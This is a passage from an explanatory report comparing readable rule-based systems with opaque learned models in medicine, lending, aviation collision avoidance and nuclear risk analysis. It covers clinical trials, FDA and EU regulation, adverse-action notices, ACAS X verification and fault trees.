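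Four randomised trials compared SmartCare with weaning by hospital staff. Lellouche and colleagues ran the first, and Rose, Schädler and Burns later each ran one with their own colleagues.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome measured | SmartCare | Usual weaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lellouche, 2006, five European hospitals | 144 | Median total time on the ventilator | 7.5 days | 12 days |
| Rose, 2008, one Australian hospital | 102 | Median time until ready to come off | 20 hours | 8 hours (difference not significant) |
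| Schädler, 2012, one German hospital | 300 | Median total time on the ventilator | 31 hours | 39 hours (difference not significant) |
| Burns, 2013, Canadian hospitals | 92 | Median time until removal of the breathing tube | 3 days | 4 days |

Rose and colleagues thought their result might reflect the quality of their usual care, since each patient had an experienced intensive care nurse who could adjust the ventilator at any time. SmartCare may help most where staff are too busy to do this. A 2014 Cochrane review pooled ten SmartCare trials with 654 patients and found that weaning was about 2.7 days shorter on average with SmartCare, though it did not show that fewer patients died.

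The INFANT trial tested software that interprets the trace of a baby's heart rate during labour. Midwives and doctors watch this trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen, and experts often disagree about what it shows. In 1995, an early version of the software did about as well as 17 experts on 50 recorded cases. All the women in INFANT had the same electronic monitoring, but for half of them the software also displayed colour-coded alerts when it classified the trace as abnormal.

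The trial enrolled about 47,000 women at 24 hospitals in Britain and Ireland and published its results in 2017. A baby died or had a serious early problem, such as signs of brain injury, in 172 births with the alerts and 171 without them, or 0.7% in both groups. Tests of a sample of the children at age two found no difference in development between the groups. Software that matched experts at reading traces did not improve outcomes for babies. Staff may already have recognised most of the dangerous traces, or the harm may have come from what happened after they recognised one, which the alerts could not change.

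### How much did explanation matter?

None of these trials compared a program that explained itself with an otherwise identical one that did not, so they can't directly measure what explanation contributed. They do show that explanation was not enough to get a program used, and often not necessary. MYCIN had some of the best explanations of its time but remained a research program, while programs that read electrocardiograms spread without showing doctors all their criteria.

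Inconvenience is a better-supported explanation. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) reviewed 70 trials of decision support and found that the feature most strongly associated with success was giving advice automatically as part of the doctor's normal work. Of the 32 systems that used a computer to give advice this way, at the time and place of the decision, and recommended an action, 30 improved practice. MYCIN recommended actions, but not automatically or at the time and place of the decision.

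Even advice that fits into the workflow can fail. Roshanov and colleagues (2013) analysed 162 trials and found that advice inside electronic records or ordering systems was less likely to succeed than other advice, perhaps because doctors see so many alerts there. Systems that required doctors to give a reason for overriding the advice were much more likely to succeed. ONCOCIN's users had hated giving reasons for trivial changes, but for important decisions, asking doctors for their reasons may help more than giving them the program's explanations. The trials had not assigned these features at random, so both reviews show associations rather than proven causes.

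Explanation probably matters more when a program gives surprising advice on a decision the doctor still makes, which is the situation MYCIN's designers had in mind. Most of the programs that entered routine care avoided that situation by checking an order, reading a single test or adjusting one machine. Their rules could be narrow enough for hospitals and manufacturers to maintain, and usually nobody had to type in the data. Each program still had to be shown to benefit patients, and INFANT's software was not shown to do so after more than 20 years of development.

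## Did medical regulators reward explicit reasoning?

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medical device, and software can count as a device. Software that doesn't count as one avoids the expense and delay of review. The FDA could therefore have encouraged readable knowledge bases by making review easier for programs that had them, or by not requiring it.

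### Competent human intervention

The FDA's first policy on medical software, drafted in 1987 and revised in 1989, did not consider how a program reasoned. Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) reports that the policy exempted software that allowed "competent human intervention" before it affected a patient. The 1989 draft explicitly exempted expert systems, as long as a clinician could use judgement and experience to check the output.

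MYCIN would have qualified because a doctor had to read its advice and write the prescription. A neural network that printed the same drug name without explanation would have had an equally good case. SmartCare, a program that adjusts a ventilator by itself, would not have qualified, however clear its rules were.

The FDA never finalized the draft and formally withdrew it in 2005. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, regulators decided that a single policy for all medical software was impractical because the technology was becoming more complex so quickly. The FDA had already approved an opaque learned model in 1995. This was PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells on cervical smears for a person to examine.

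### The four conditions of the Cures Act

In December 2016, Congress gave readable software a possible legal advantage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
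3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The independent-review condition comes closest to rewarding inspectability, because a developer who shows doctors the basis for a recommendation may avoid FDA review. But that basis could be a clinical study rather than a readable rule. The condition also requires only that the software be intended to let doctors review the basis, so the developer does not have to show that they actually do.

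### How much must the doctor see?

The Act does not specify how much of the basis for a program's advice a doctor needs to see, so the FDA set out its interpretation in guidance. The guidance is not binding, but developers who ignore it risk selling an unauthorised device. An earlier draft was lenient towards some low-risk software even if clinicians could not evaluate the basis for its advice. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the final version of September 2022 dropped this leniency.

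In that version, the FDA recommended a plain-language description of the inputs, the logic or methods, the data behind them and the results of validation studies. It also recommended that the output show relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. According to an FDA presentation, machine-learned software could also qualify if professionals could review the basis for its recommendations.

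The FDA treated any software that gave a risk score, a single specific recommendation or advice on an urgent decision as a device, even when its workings were fully disclosed. Its reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Software that calculated a heart-risk score therefore counted as a device even if a doctor could work out the same score on paper.

Developers and some politicians objected. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added restrictions that were arguably not in the law. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger say the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", especially for companies that wanted to protect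 proprietary methods.

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The main changes were:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods |
| Amount of detail | Inputs, logic or methods, data and validation, in plain language | The information most relevant to the decision first, with more available as appropriate |
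| A single recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Device | The same leniency for some scores |
| Advice on urgent decisions | Device | Device |

The new version makes it easier to qualify without disclosing the logic in detail. The FDA (2026) says the information should not overload the user. The experiments on apartment prices, where a visible formula seemed to distract people, give this concern some support. But a doctor who gets only a summary of the general approach can't dispute a particular rule the way the microbiologists working on MYCIN could.

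Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that gives risk scores or likely diagnoses may harm patients if nobody has validated it properly. They also point out that the FDA can withdraw its leniency whenever it thinks this necessary. It had not done so by September 2026, when its official page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed the January version as current.

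### One alert and one neural network

One of the FDA's examples is a rule-based alert that flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The FDA does not count the alert as a device if the doctor can review its basis. That should be easy, because the doctor needs only the test result, the laboratory's normal range and the drug order. Since the FDA does not review such an alert, the hospital and the software's supplier are left to find any faults, such as the one in Boston's similar digoxin alert.

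A neural network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, like those in the Michigan experiment, is a device because it analyses an image. Adding a heatmap, or even a complete explanation of every step, would not change that. A program that applies hand-written rules to an electrocardiogram is also a device because of the type of input it analyses, however readable its reasoning is.

The independent-review condition matters more when a program works from written records. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA doesn't specify the kind of algorithm, but it could be a neural network. The FDA considers the program a device because doctors don't learn exactly which information it uses, whether the development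 and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

A developer could disclose the inputs and the data for any neural network. Identifying the influential variables is harder, because the developer would need an explanation method, and the explanation might not match the network's computation. But the guidance doesn't require each internal step to have a medical meaning, so a network could in principle satisfy it.

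Two other examples show more clearly that the FDA can treat similar programs differently because of what they show the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient and the other ranks depression drugs, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device.

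A program can lose this advantage if its predictions are urgent. The FDA may be lenient with a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, it needs authorisation, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction.

MYCIN would probably have had a mixed result with the FDA. The agency is lenient towards software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is appropriate. But bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, so a program advising on its treatment would probably need authorisation, even with WHY and HOW commands.

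Developers generally decide for themselves whether their software meets the conditions. The FDA suggests that some may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendations, but it does not routinely check the software before sale. Doctors therefore have to catch bad advice from exempt products, and they often fail to do so even when the evidence is in front of them. The government can bring exempt software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but someone has to notice the danger first.

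### What the FDA accepts from opaque devices

Developers of opaque models have had little difficulty getting products authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update of the FDA's public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. That update covers decisions up to 29 June. The FDA authorised 42 of these devices between 1995 and 2015, and 335 in 2025.

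Most AI devices authorised by the FDA work with images. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,430 devices authorised through 2025. The share was almost the same in the first half of 2026, at 135 of 181. Image data suit neural networks, but the Cures Act also affects the list's make-up, because it exempts much of the software that works from written records and none of the software that reads images.

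The list can't show whether explicit systems had an easier or harder time with the FDA. The agency compiles it by searching public summaries and device classifications for terms associated with AI, so it may omit a rule-based device whose maker never used those terms. The agency warns that the list is incomplete.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* reports that about 96% of the devices (1,553) reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Another 40 used the De Novo route, for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

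For 510(k) clearance, a new device must have the same intended use as the older device it is compared with. It can use different technology if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. A company can therefore compare a neural network with an earlier product by measuring how well both perform, without explaining what each weight does. For software that marks possible tumours, the company might run it on stored scans with known diagnoses, or compare how well radiologists read scans with and without it.

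Good performance on stored scans does not guarantee that patients will benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The remaining devices may still have been tested, since companies may have given the FDA studies that they never registered as trials. But the figures show how rarely anyone has tested whether these devices benefit patients, as the INFANT trial did for fetal heart monitoring.

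The FDA usually authorises a locked version of a model, which does not keep learning from new patients, so the product on sale is the one the company tested. A significant change normally requires another submission. Because an AI model may need retraining, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the company specifies future changes and how it will test them and assess their effects. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the model still finds a set share of tumours in a fixed collection of scans. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

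These plans partly make up for the lack of readable structure. Someone who edits a rule can see exactly what has changed, but retraining a network may alter millions of weights, so the company has to test the new version to show that it still works.

### IDx-DR and its lesion detectors

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It was a harder case for the FDA because no doctor has to interpret the images. A clinic without an eye specialist can use it to decide whether to refer a patient. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, making it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system on the market.

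Its developers, led by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, built separate detectors for the signs eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another part of the system combines the detectors' results into a decision, so no single network goes straight from a photograph to a diagnosis.

Abràmoff and his colleagues argued that this design made the system easier to justify and more reliable. Each detector looks for a sign known to be linked to the disease, and testers can test it separately. If one detector misses a lesion, another may still find a different sign. The company's researchers also reported that image changes too slight for a person to notice could badly mislead a network that judged the whole photograph, but affected a system built on lesion detectors less.

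The design is only partly inspectable. A doctor can understand what a detector for bleeding is supposed to find, but the detectors are neural networks, so their internal workings remain opaque. The clinic receives a recommendation to refer the patient or to test again in 12 months, without the reasoning behind it.

The FDA also had direct evidence of accuracy. In a trial at ten primary care sites, 819 patients had fully analysable results. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 others (90%). Specialists set the reference standard by grading more detailed images of the same patients' eyes.

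The lesion detectors may have made reviewers more confident in IDx-DR's results, but the published decision doesn't separate their effect from that of the trial. The FDA then required developers of later devices of this type to describe the algorithm, measure its accuracy in clinical testing, show that the intended users can operate the device, provide training and have a procedure for assessing changes. It did not require them to use detectors for named lesions.

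### Generative AI

The FDA is considering what to require of medical devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices' risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one idea is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do.

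The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the two axes of the proposed risk framework: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first resembles the old question about competent human intervention. Neither axis depends on whether a person can read the model's reasoning. The FDA's paper is not yet policy, and the agency has received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

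### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers explicit systems as well as learned ones. Its definition of AI includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gave early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of this approach, so a program like MYCIN would count as AI under the Act.

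The Act does not cover systems that only carry out operations automatically using rules written by people. A basic potassium alert might therefore be too simple to count as AI under the Act, although the boundary between executing a rule and drawing a conclusion from it is not always clear. The alert may still count as a medical device under separate European law.

The Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make it record events automatically, and ensure it is suitably accurate and secure. They must also make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it.

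These requirements apply to both rules and neural networks. The documentation must explain the system's general logic and the reasons for the main design choices, which resembles the design rationale that Clancey wanted for MYCIN's rules. But a developer can describe a network's architecture and training without being able to give a medical reason for each output. Explicit systems that are not trained on data do require less work in one respect, because most of the Act's data-quality requirements then apply only to the data used for testing.

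People affected by some high-risk decisions will also have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions about public benefits and credit, among others, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Such a right would have helped applicants in Colorado who saw only "Eligibility Denied", although explaining one decision doesn't necessarily reveal the whole rule.

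The 2024 text of the EU AI Act scheduled the high-risk requirements for August 2026 in areas such as benefits and August 2027 in medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law, so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to these products directly.

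Under the FDA's 1980s policy, whether software was exempt depended on human review. The Cures Act kept human review and added disclosure, which gave explicit reasoning its only real advantage. That advantage applies only to software that gives professionals non-urgent advice from written information. For products that need FDA authorisation, measured performance has mattered most. The European Act requires documentation, testing and human oversight, but does not favour a readable model over an opaque one that meets the same requirements.

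## Did explicit structure earn trust in lending, aviation and nuclear power?

The FDA can authorise a medical device even if nobody can say why it reached a particular answer. American lenders, however, have had to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, or explain how to get them, since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Scorecards suit this requirement because they are simple models from which reasons are easy to extract.

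### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard assigns points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Statisticians usually fit the points to the records of past borrowers, often scaling them so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. A person can read every part of a scorecard, although, like the kidney equation, it is not an expert system.

Suppose a lender's pass mark is 180 points, and an applicant scores 125:

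| Factor | Applicant's record | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 90% | 15 | 46 | 50 |
| Missed payments in two years | 2 | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 9 years | 65 | 55 | 57 |
| Total | | 125 | 181 | 205 |

If every 20 points double the odds of repayment, an applicant who falls 55 points short of the pass mark has odds 2^(55/20) ≈ 6.7 times worse than a borrower at the pass mark. If the odds at the pass mark are 20 to 1, this applicant's are about 3 to 1.

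The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, describes two ways to choose the reasons. If the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, the biggest shortfalls are credit in use (31 points), missed payments (25) and time at the address (10). Comparing the applicant with everyone who applied puts missed payments first (40), ahead of credit in use (35). The commentary accepts either method, or any other that gives similar results. So even when a model is simple enough to check on paper, the main reason for a refusal depends on which comparison the lender chooses.

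The lender cannot just say that the score was too low. It must name factors that the scorecard actually used, and it cannot leave out a principal one, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the connection with repayment is obscure. But the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or why that matters. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

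Congress wanted lenders to give refused applicants reasons they could use. The legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples. An applicant who is told about missed payments that were someone else's can dispute them. But the notice doesn't show how many points each item received, so the applicant can't tell from it whether 20 was an unfair score for two missed payments. Usually only the lender's staff, the supplier of the scoring system or a bank examiner can check that.

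### Fraud detection without a notice

Card companies also began with readable rules. In the late 1980s, American Express introduced the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system with hundreds of rules that helped staff decide whether to approve unusual charges. HNC Software launched Falcon, a neural network fraud detector, in 1992. In 1994, Ghosh and Reilly of Nestor described a neural network that their company had developed and Mellon Bank was using. On two months of later account activity, it found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as rule-based procedures did, with a twentieth of the false alarms.

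Regulation B generally doesn't count a blocked purchase as a refusal of credit, so the bank doesn't have to give the cardholder a statement of reasons. Fraud detection also suited neural networks because a customer can often clear up a mistaken block with a phone call, and the bank usually learns within weeks whether a charge was fraudulent. It can therefore measure a detector's errors quickly and retrain it. A loan, by contrast, may take years to go bad, and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

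The people who investigated alerts still wanted some explanation. HNC's patent on its method, filed in 1992, describes "reason codes" that indicate how much particular variables contributed to a score. No law required these codes for a blocked purchase, but they helped staff decide what to check first.

Some lenders used learned models despite the duty to give reasons. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) recalled in a speech that a predecessor had noted the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting as early as 1997. The duty made such models harder to use, because developers had to find a way to state reasons as well as predict who would repay.

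### When the lender cannot explain its model

The reasons for a credit decision are harder to extract when factors interact. Suppose a neural network penalises missed payments heavily only if the borrower is also close to the credit limit. Removing either fact would remove most of the penalty, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. In a scorecard, each factor contributes its own points regardless of the others.

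The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that writes Regulation B, addressed this problem in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. It states that lenders must give reasons whatever technology they use, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. They may use an explanation method that approximates the model, but they must be able to validate the approximation. The circular warns that this may not be possible for less interpretable models.

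A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with lenders that picked the nearest reason from a standard checklist. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. Telling the applicant "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. Similarly, "purchasing history" would usually be too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit for using businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs, a reason few customers would guess.

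The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. According to the notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The CFPB did not question the documents' analysis or conclusions in the notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*.

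The duty remains because it comes from the law, which the circulars only interpreted. The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. In *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the law firm Cooley lists three changes: the rule eliminates the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the notices. Under the effects test, critics could challenge a neutral-looking factor because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Without the test, a critic may be able to see such a factor in a scorecard but has less power to challenge it under federal credit law. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over the changes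 on 29 October.

Some states are adding their own requirements. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Customers could then check the inputs more fully than a four-item notice allows, but they might still be unable to check the model.

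### What bank examiners look for

Bank regulators have a different concern, that a bad model can lose a bank money. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. Such reviewers have much of what outsiders lacked in Colorado and Arkansas.

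The guidance doesn't require a readable model. A bank may examine a model's theory to judge whether its design is sound. For some models, the agencies think it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the results with another model's. The bank should also compare the model's predictions with what happened. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

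This guidance covers statistical scorecards but not software that only follows fixed rules, with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover yet. A simple rule base may therefore get less attention than a scorecard, although the Boston hospital alerts show that simple rules can fail for years. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinds that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

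In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) covers ordinary business activities, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says these include credit decisions and fraud detection. Explainability is one of several factors examiners can consider, along with others such as a system's independence and whether people can reverse its decisions. The framework suggests that banks classify each use by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. It is not binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

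### TCAS II and its hand-written logic

Aviation offers a clearer test of readability, because engineers replaced a readable system with a less readable one that did the same job. The older system, TCAS II, warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. US airliners have had to carry it since the early 1990s. It works independently of air traffic control by exchanging radio signals with the other aircraft.

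The logic starts by estimating the time until the two aircraft are closest:

time = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are about 30 seconds from their closest approach. TCAS II issues an advisory if this time is below a threshold, which ranges from 15 to 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also likely to be too close vertically. It projects the separation if the pilot climbed and if the pilot descended, and generally chooses the direction that gives more. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

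Engineers wrote this logic by hand and added special cases as they found problems. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson and colleagues turned the requirements into a formal specification for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using diagrams and tables that engineers and pilots could review. Heimdahl and Leveson later checked parts of the specification with a program that, like ONCOCIN's checker, looked for conflicting and missing conditions. The program found some of both, along with false alarms.

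Readable logic also allowed experts to find a dangerous flaw in TCAS II, but it was not corrected in time. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS II told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but a controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and they did. With both aircraft descending, TCAS II should have reversed its advice to the cargo crew, but its logic did not do so. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

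European specialists had proposed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later concluded that the change would have prevented the collision if the cargo crew had obeyed the reversed advice. A revised standard with better reversal logic did not appear until 2008. The specialists had the access and skill to find the flaw, but correcting it required international agreement, testing and new software in thousands of aircraft.

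### ACAS X and its computed tables

By then, the hand-written rules had become hard to change, because a correction for one kind of encounter could cause problems in another. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed that engineers stop writing the rules and let a computer work out the best advice from a model of how aircraft move. The FAA developed this idea into ACAS X.

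The model describes a situation by the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the advice already given. It assigns probabilities to what may happen next, since pilots respond at different speeds and the other aircraft may turn or climb. Engineers also assign a cost to each undesirable event. A near-collision costs far more than an alert, and reversing earlier advice costs something too. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using the formula

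cost of advice now = immediate cost + Σ (probability of each next situation × lowest expected cost from there)

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near-collision and 2 to an alert. In one situation, the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% with no alert and 0.1% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 5 without an alert and 1 + 2 = 3 with a climb advisory, so the system issues the advisory. In a safer situation, the chances might be 0.2% and 0.05%. The expected penalty is then 2 without an alert and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 with the advisory, so the system issues no alert.

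The computer does this in advance for millions of situations and stores the results in tables. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up the advice with the lowest penalty.

Each entry in the tables has a definite meaning, but there are far too many to read, and no engineer wrote down a reason for any of them. The model that produced the tables is easier to inspect. A pilot can dispute the assumed reaction time, and an airline can argue for a larger penalty on unnecessary alerts. The engineers can then change the assumption or penalty and recompute the tables. A single piece of bad advice may be harder to fix, because changing a penalty to correct it can alter the advice in many other situations.

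Regulators and airlines could compare ACAS X with TCAS II, the system they already knew. Lincoln Laboratory had built statistical models of encounters from radar recordings of American airspace, which let researchers run both systems on the same simulated flights. The simulations with ACAS X had fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts, so the improvement in safety did not come from warning pilots more often. The FAA began flight tests in 2013. After years of revising the tables and committee review, American and European standards bodies published a joint standard for the airliner version in 2018.

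The change from TCAS II to ACAS X made little difference to what pilots could inspect. TCAS II never showed them the logic behind "Climb, climb", and they would have no time to read it. ACAS X gives the same kinds of instruction on the same kinds of display. Its engineers no longer have a set of rules they can read line by line, but they now have an explicit list of goals and assumptions.

Simulations can miss rare situations, so researchers also used formal verification, which proves properties mathematically. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a piece of advice is certain to keep two aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot responds with a set delay and acceleration and that the other aircraft follows a simple path. They proved these conditions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the advice in the tables. In 2015, they reported situations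 in which a development version gave advice that did not guarantee separation, even though other advice would have.

Not all of these cases were mistakes in the usual sense. ACAS X minimises the average penalty, so it may accept a small risk now to avoid a needless alert, because it can strengthen its advice later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also analysed sequences of advice. They worked closely with the development team, which could examine the cases before the standard was finished. The proof required a precise description of safe behaviour and tables that a computer could search, but not readable rules.

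Other researchers used a search program to look for the likeliest chains of events that still led to near-collisions. The search helped find weaknesses that ordinary random simulation might take a very long time to reach. It needs a simulator rather than access to the tables, so it would also work on an opaque model.

A version of ACAS X for drones had tables of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them in less than 3 megabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some of these networks had several desirable properties, such as advising a strong turn in certain dangerous encounters. They also found an input for which one network violated another required property. The networks were research prototypes with only 300 hidden units each, but the experiment shows that people can check particular properties of a neural network they can't read,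 if they can state what it must do.

### Fault trees

Nuclear engineers needed to estimate the probability of accidents, such as meltdowns, that had almost never happened. They did have some records of pumps, valves and generators failing. A fault tree combines the probabilities of such failures to estimate how likely a larger one is. It starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Like a Bayesian network, a fault tree shows which events depend on which, but in its basic form each event either happens or doesn't.

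Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails with probability 0.01. Cooling fails only if both pumps do. If their failures are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a flood or a shared power failure can disable both pumps at once, with probability 0.001. The tree needs an OR gate above the AND gate, and the probability becomes

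0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times higher. Improving the pumps until each fails once in 1,000 attempts would barely help, because the shared cause would keep the probability at about 0.001.

A reader can see from the tree whether the analyst included the shared cause and can object if it is missing, just as they could object to a missing arrow in a Bayesian network. But few plants have enough records of joint failures to settle what the probability should be.

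### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer. His team analysed two American reactors, using event trees to trace what could happen after a problem such as a broken pipe, and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the public's risk from 100 reactors with the risk from falling meteorites, and politicians and the industry tended to quote that comparison.

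Critics could dispute particular steps. A panel of the American Physical Society found that the 1974 draft had greatly underestimated later cancer deaths because it left out most of the long-term exposure from contaminated ground, and the final version raised its estimates. Other critics pointed to a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up.

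The study's treatment of shared causes was also open to dispute. Where the team lacked data, they sometimes took a lower limit that assumed independence and an upper limit that assumed complete dependence, then used the geometric mean. For the two pumps, the limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, which gives

√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001

This figure is just the midpoint between two extremes on a logarithmic scale. It happens to be close to the earlier result with a shared cause, but nothing about the pumps justifies it. Because the study described the procedure, a critic could reject it and repeat the calculation with another number.

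The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group supported fault trees and event trees and recommended using them more widely in regulation. But it found that the study used weak data and poor statistics, and concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also said that the study's executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

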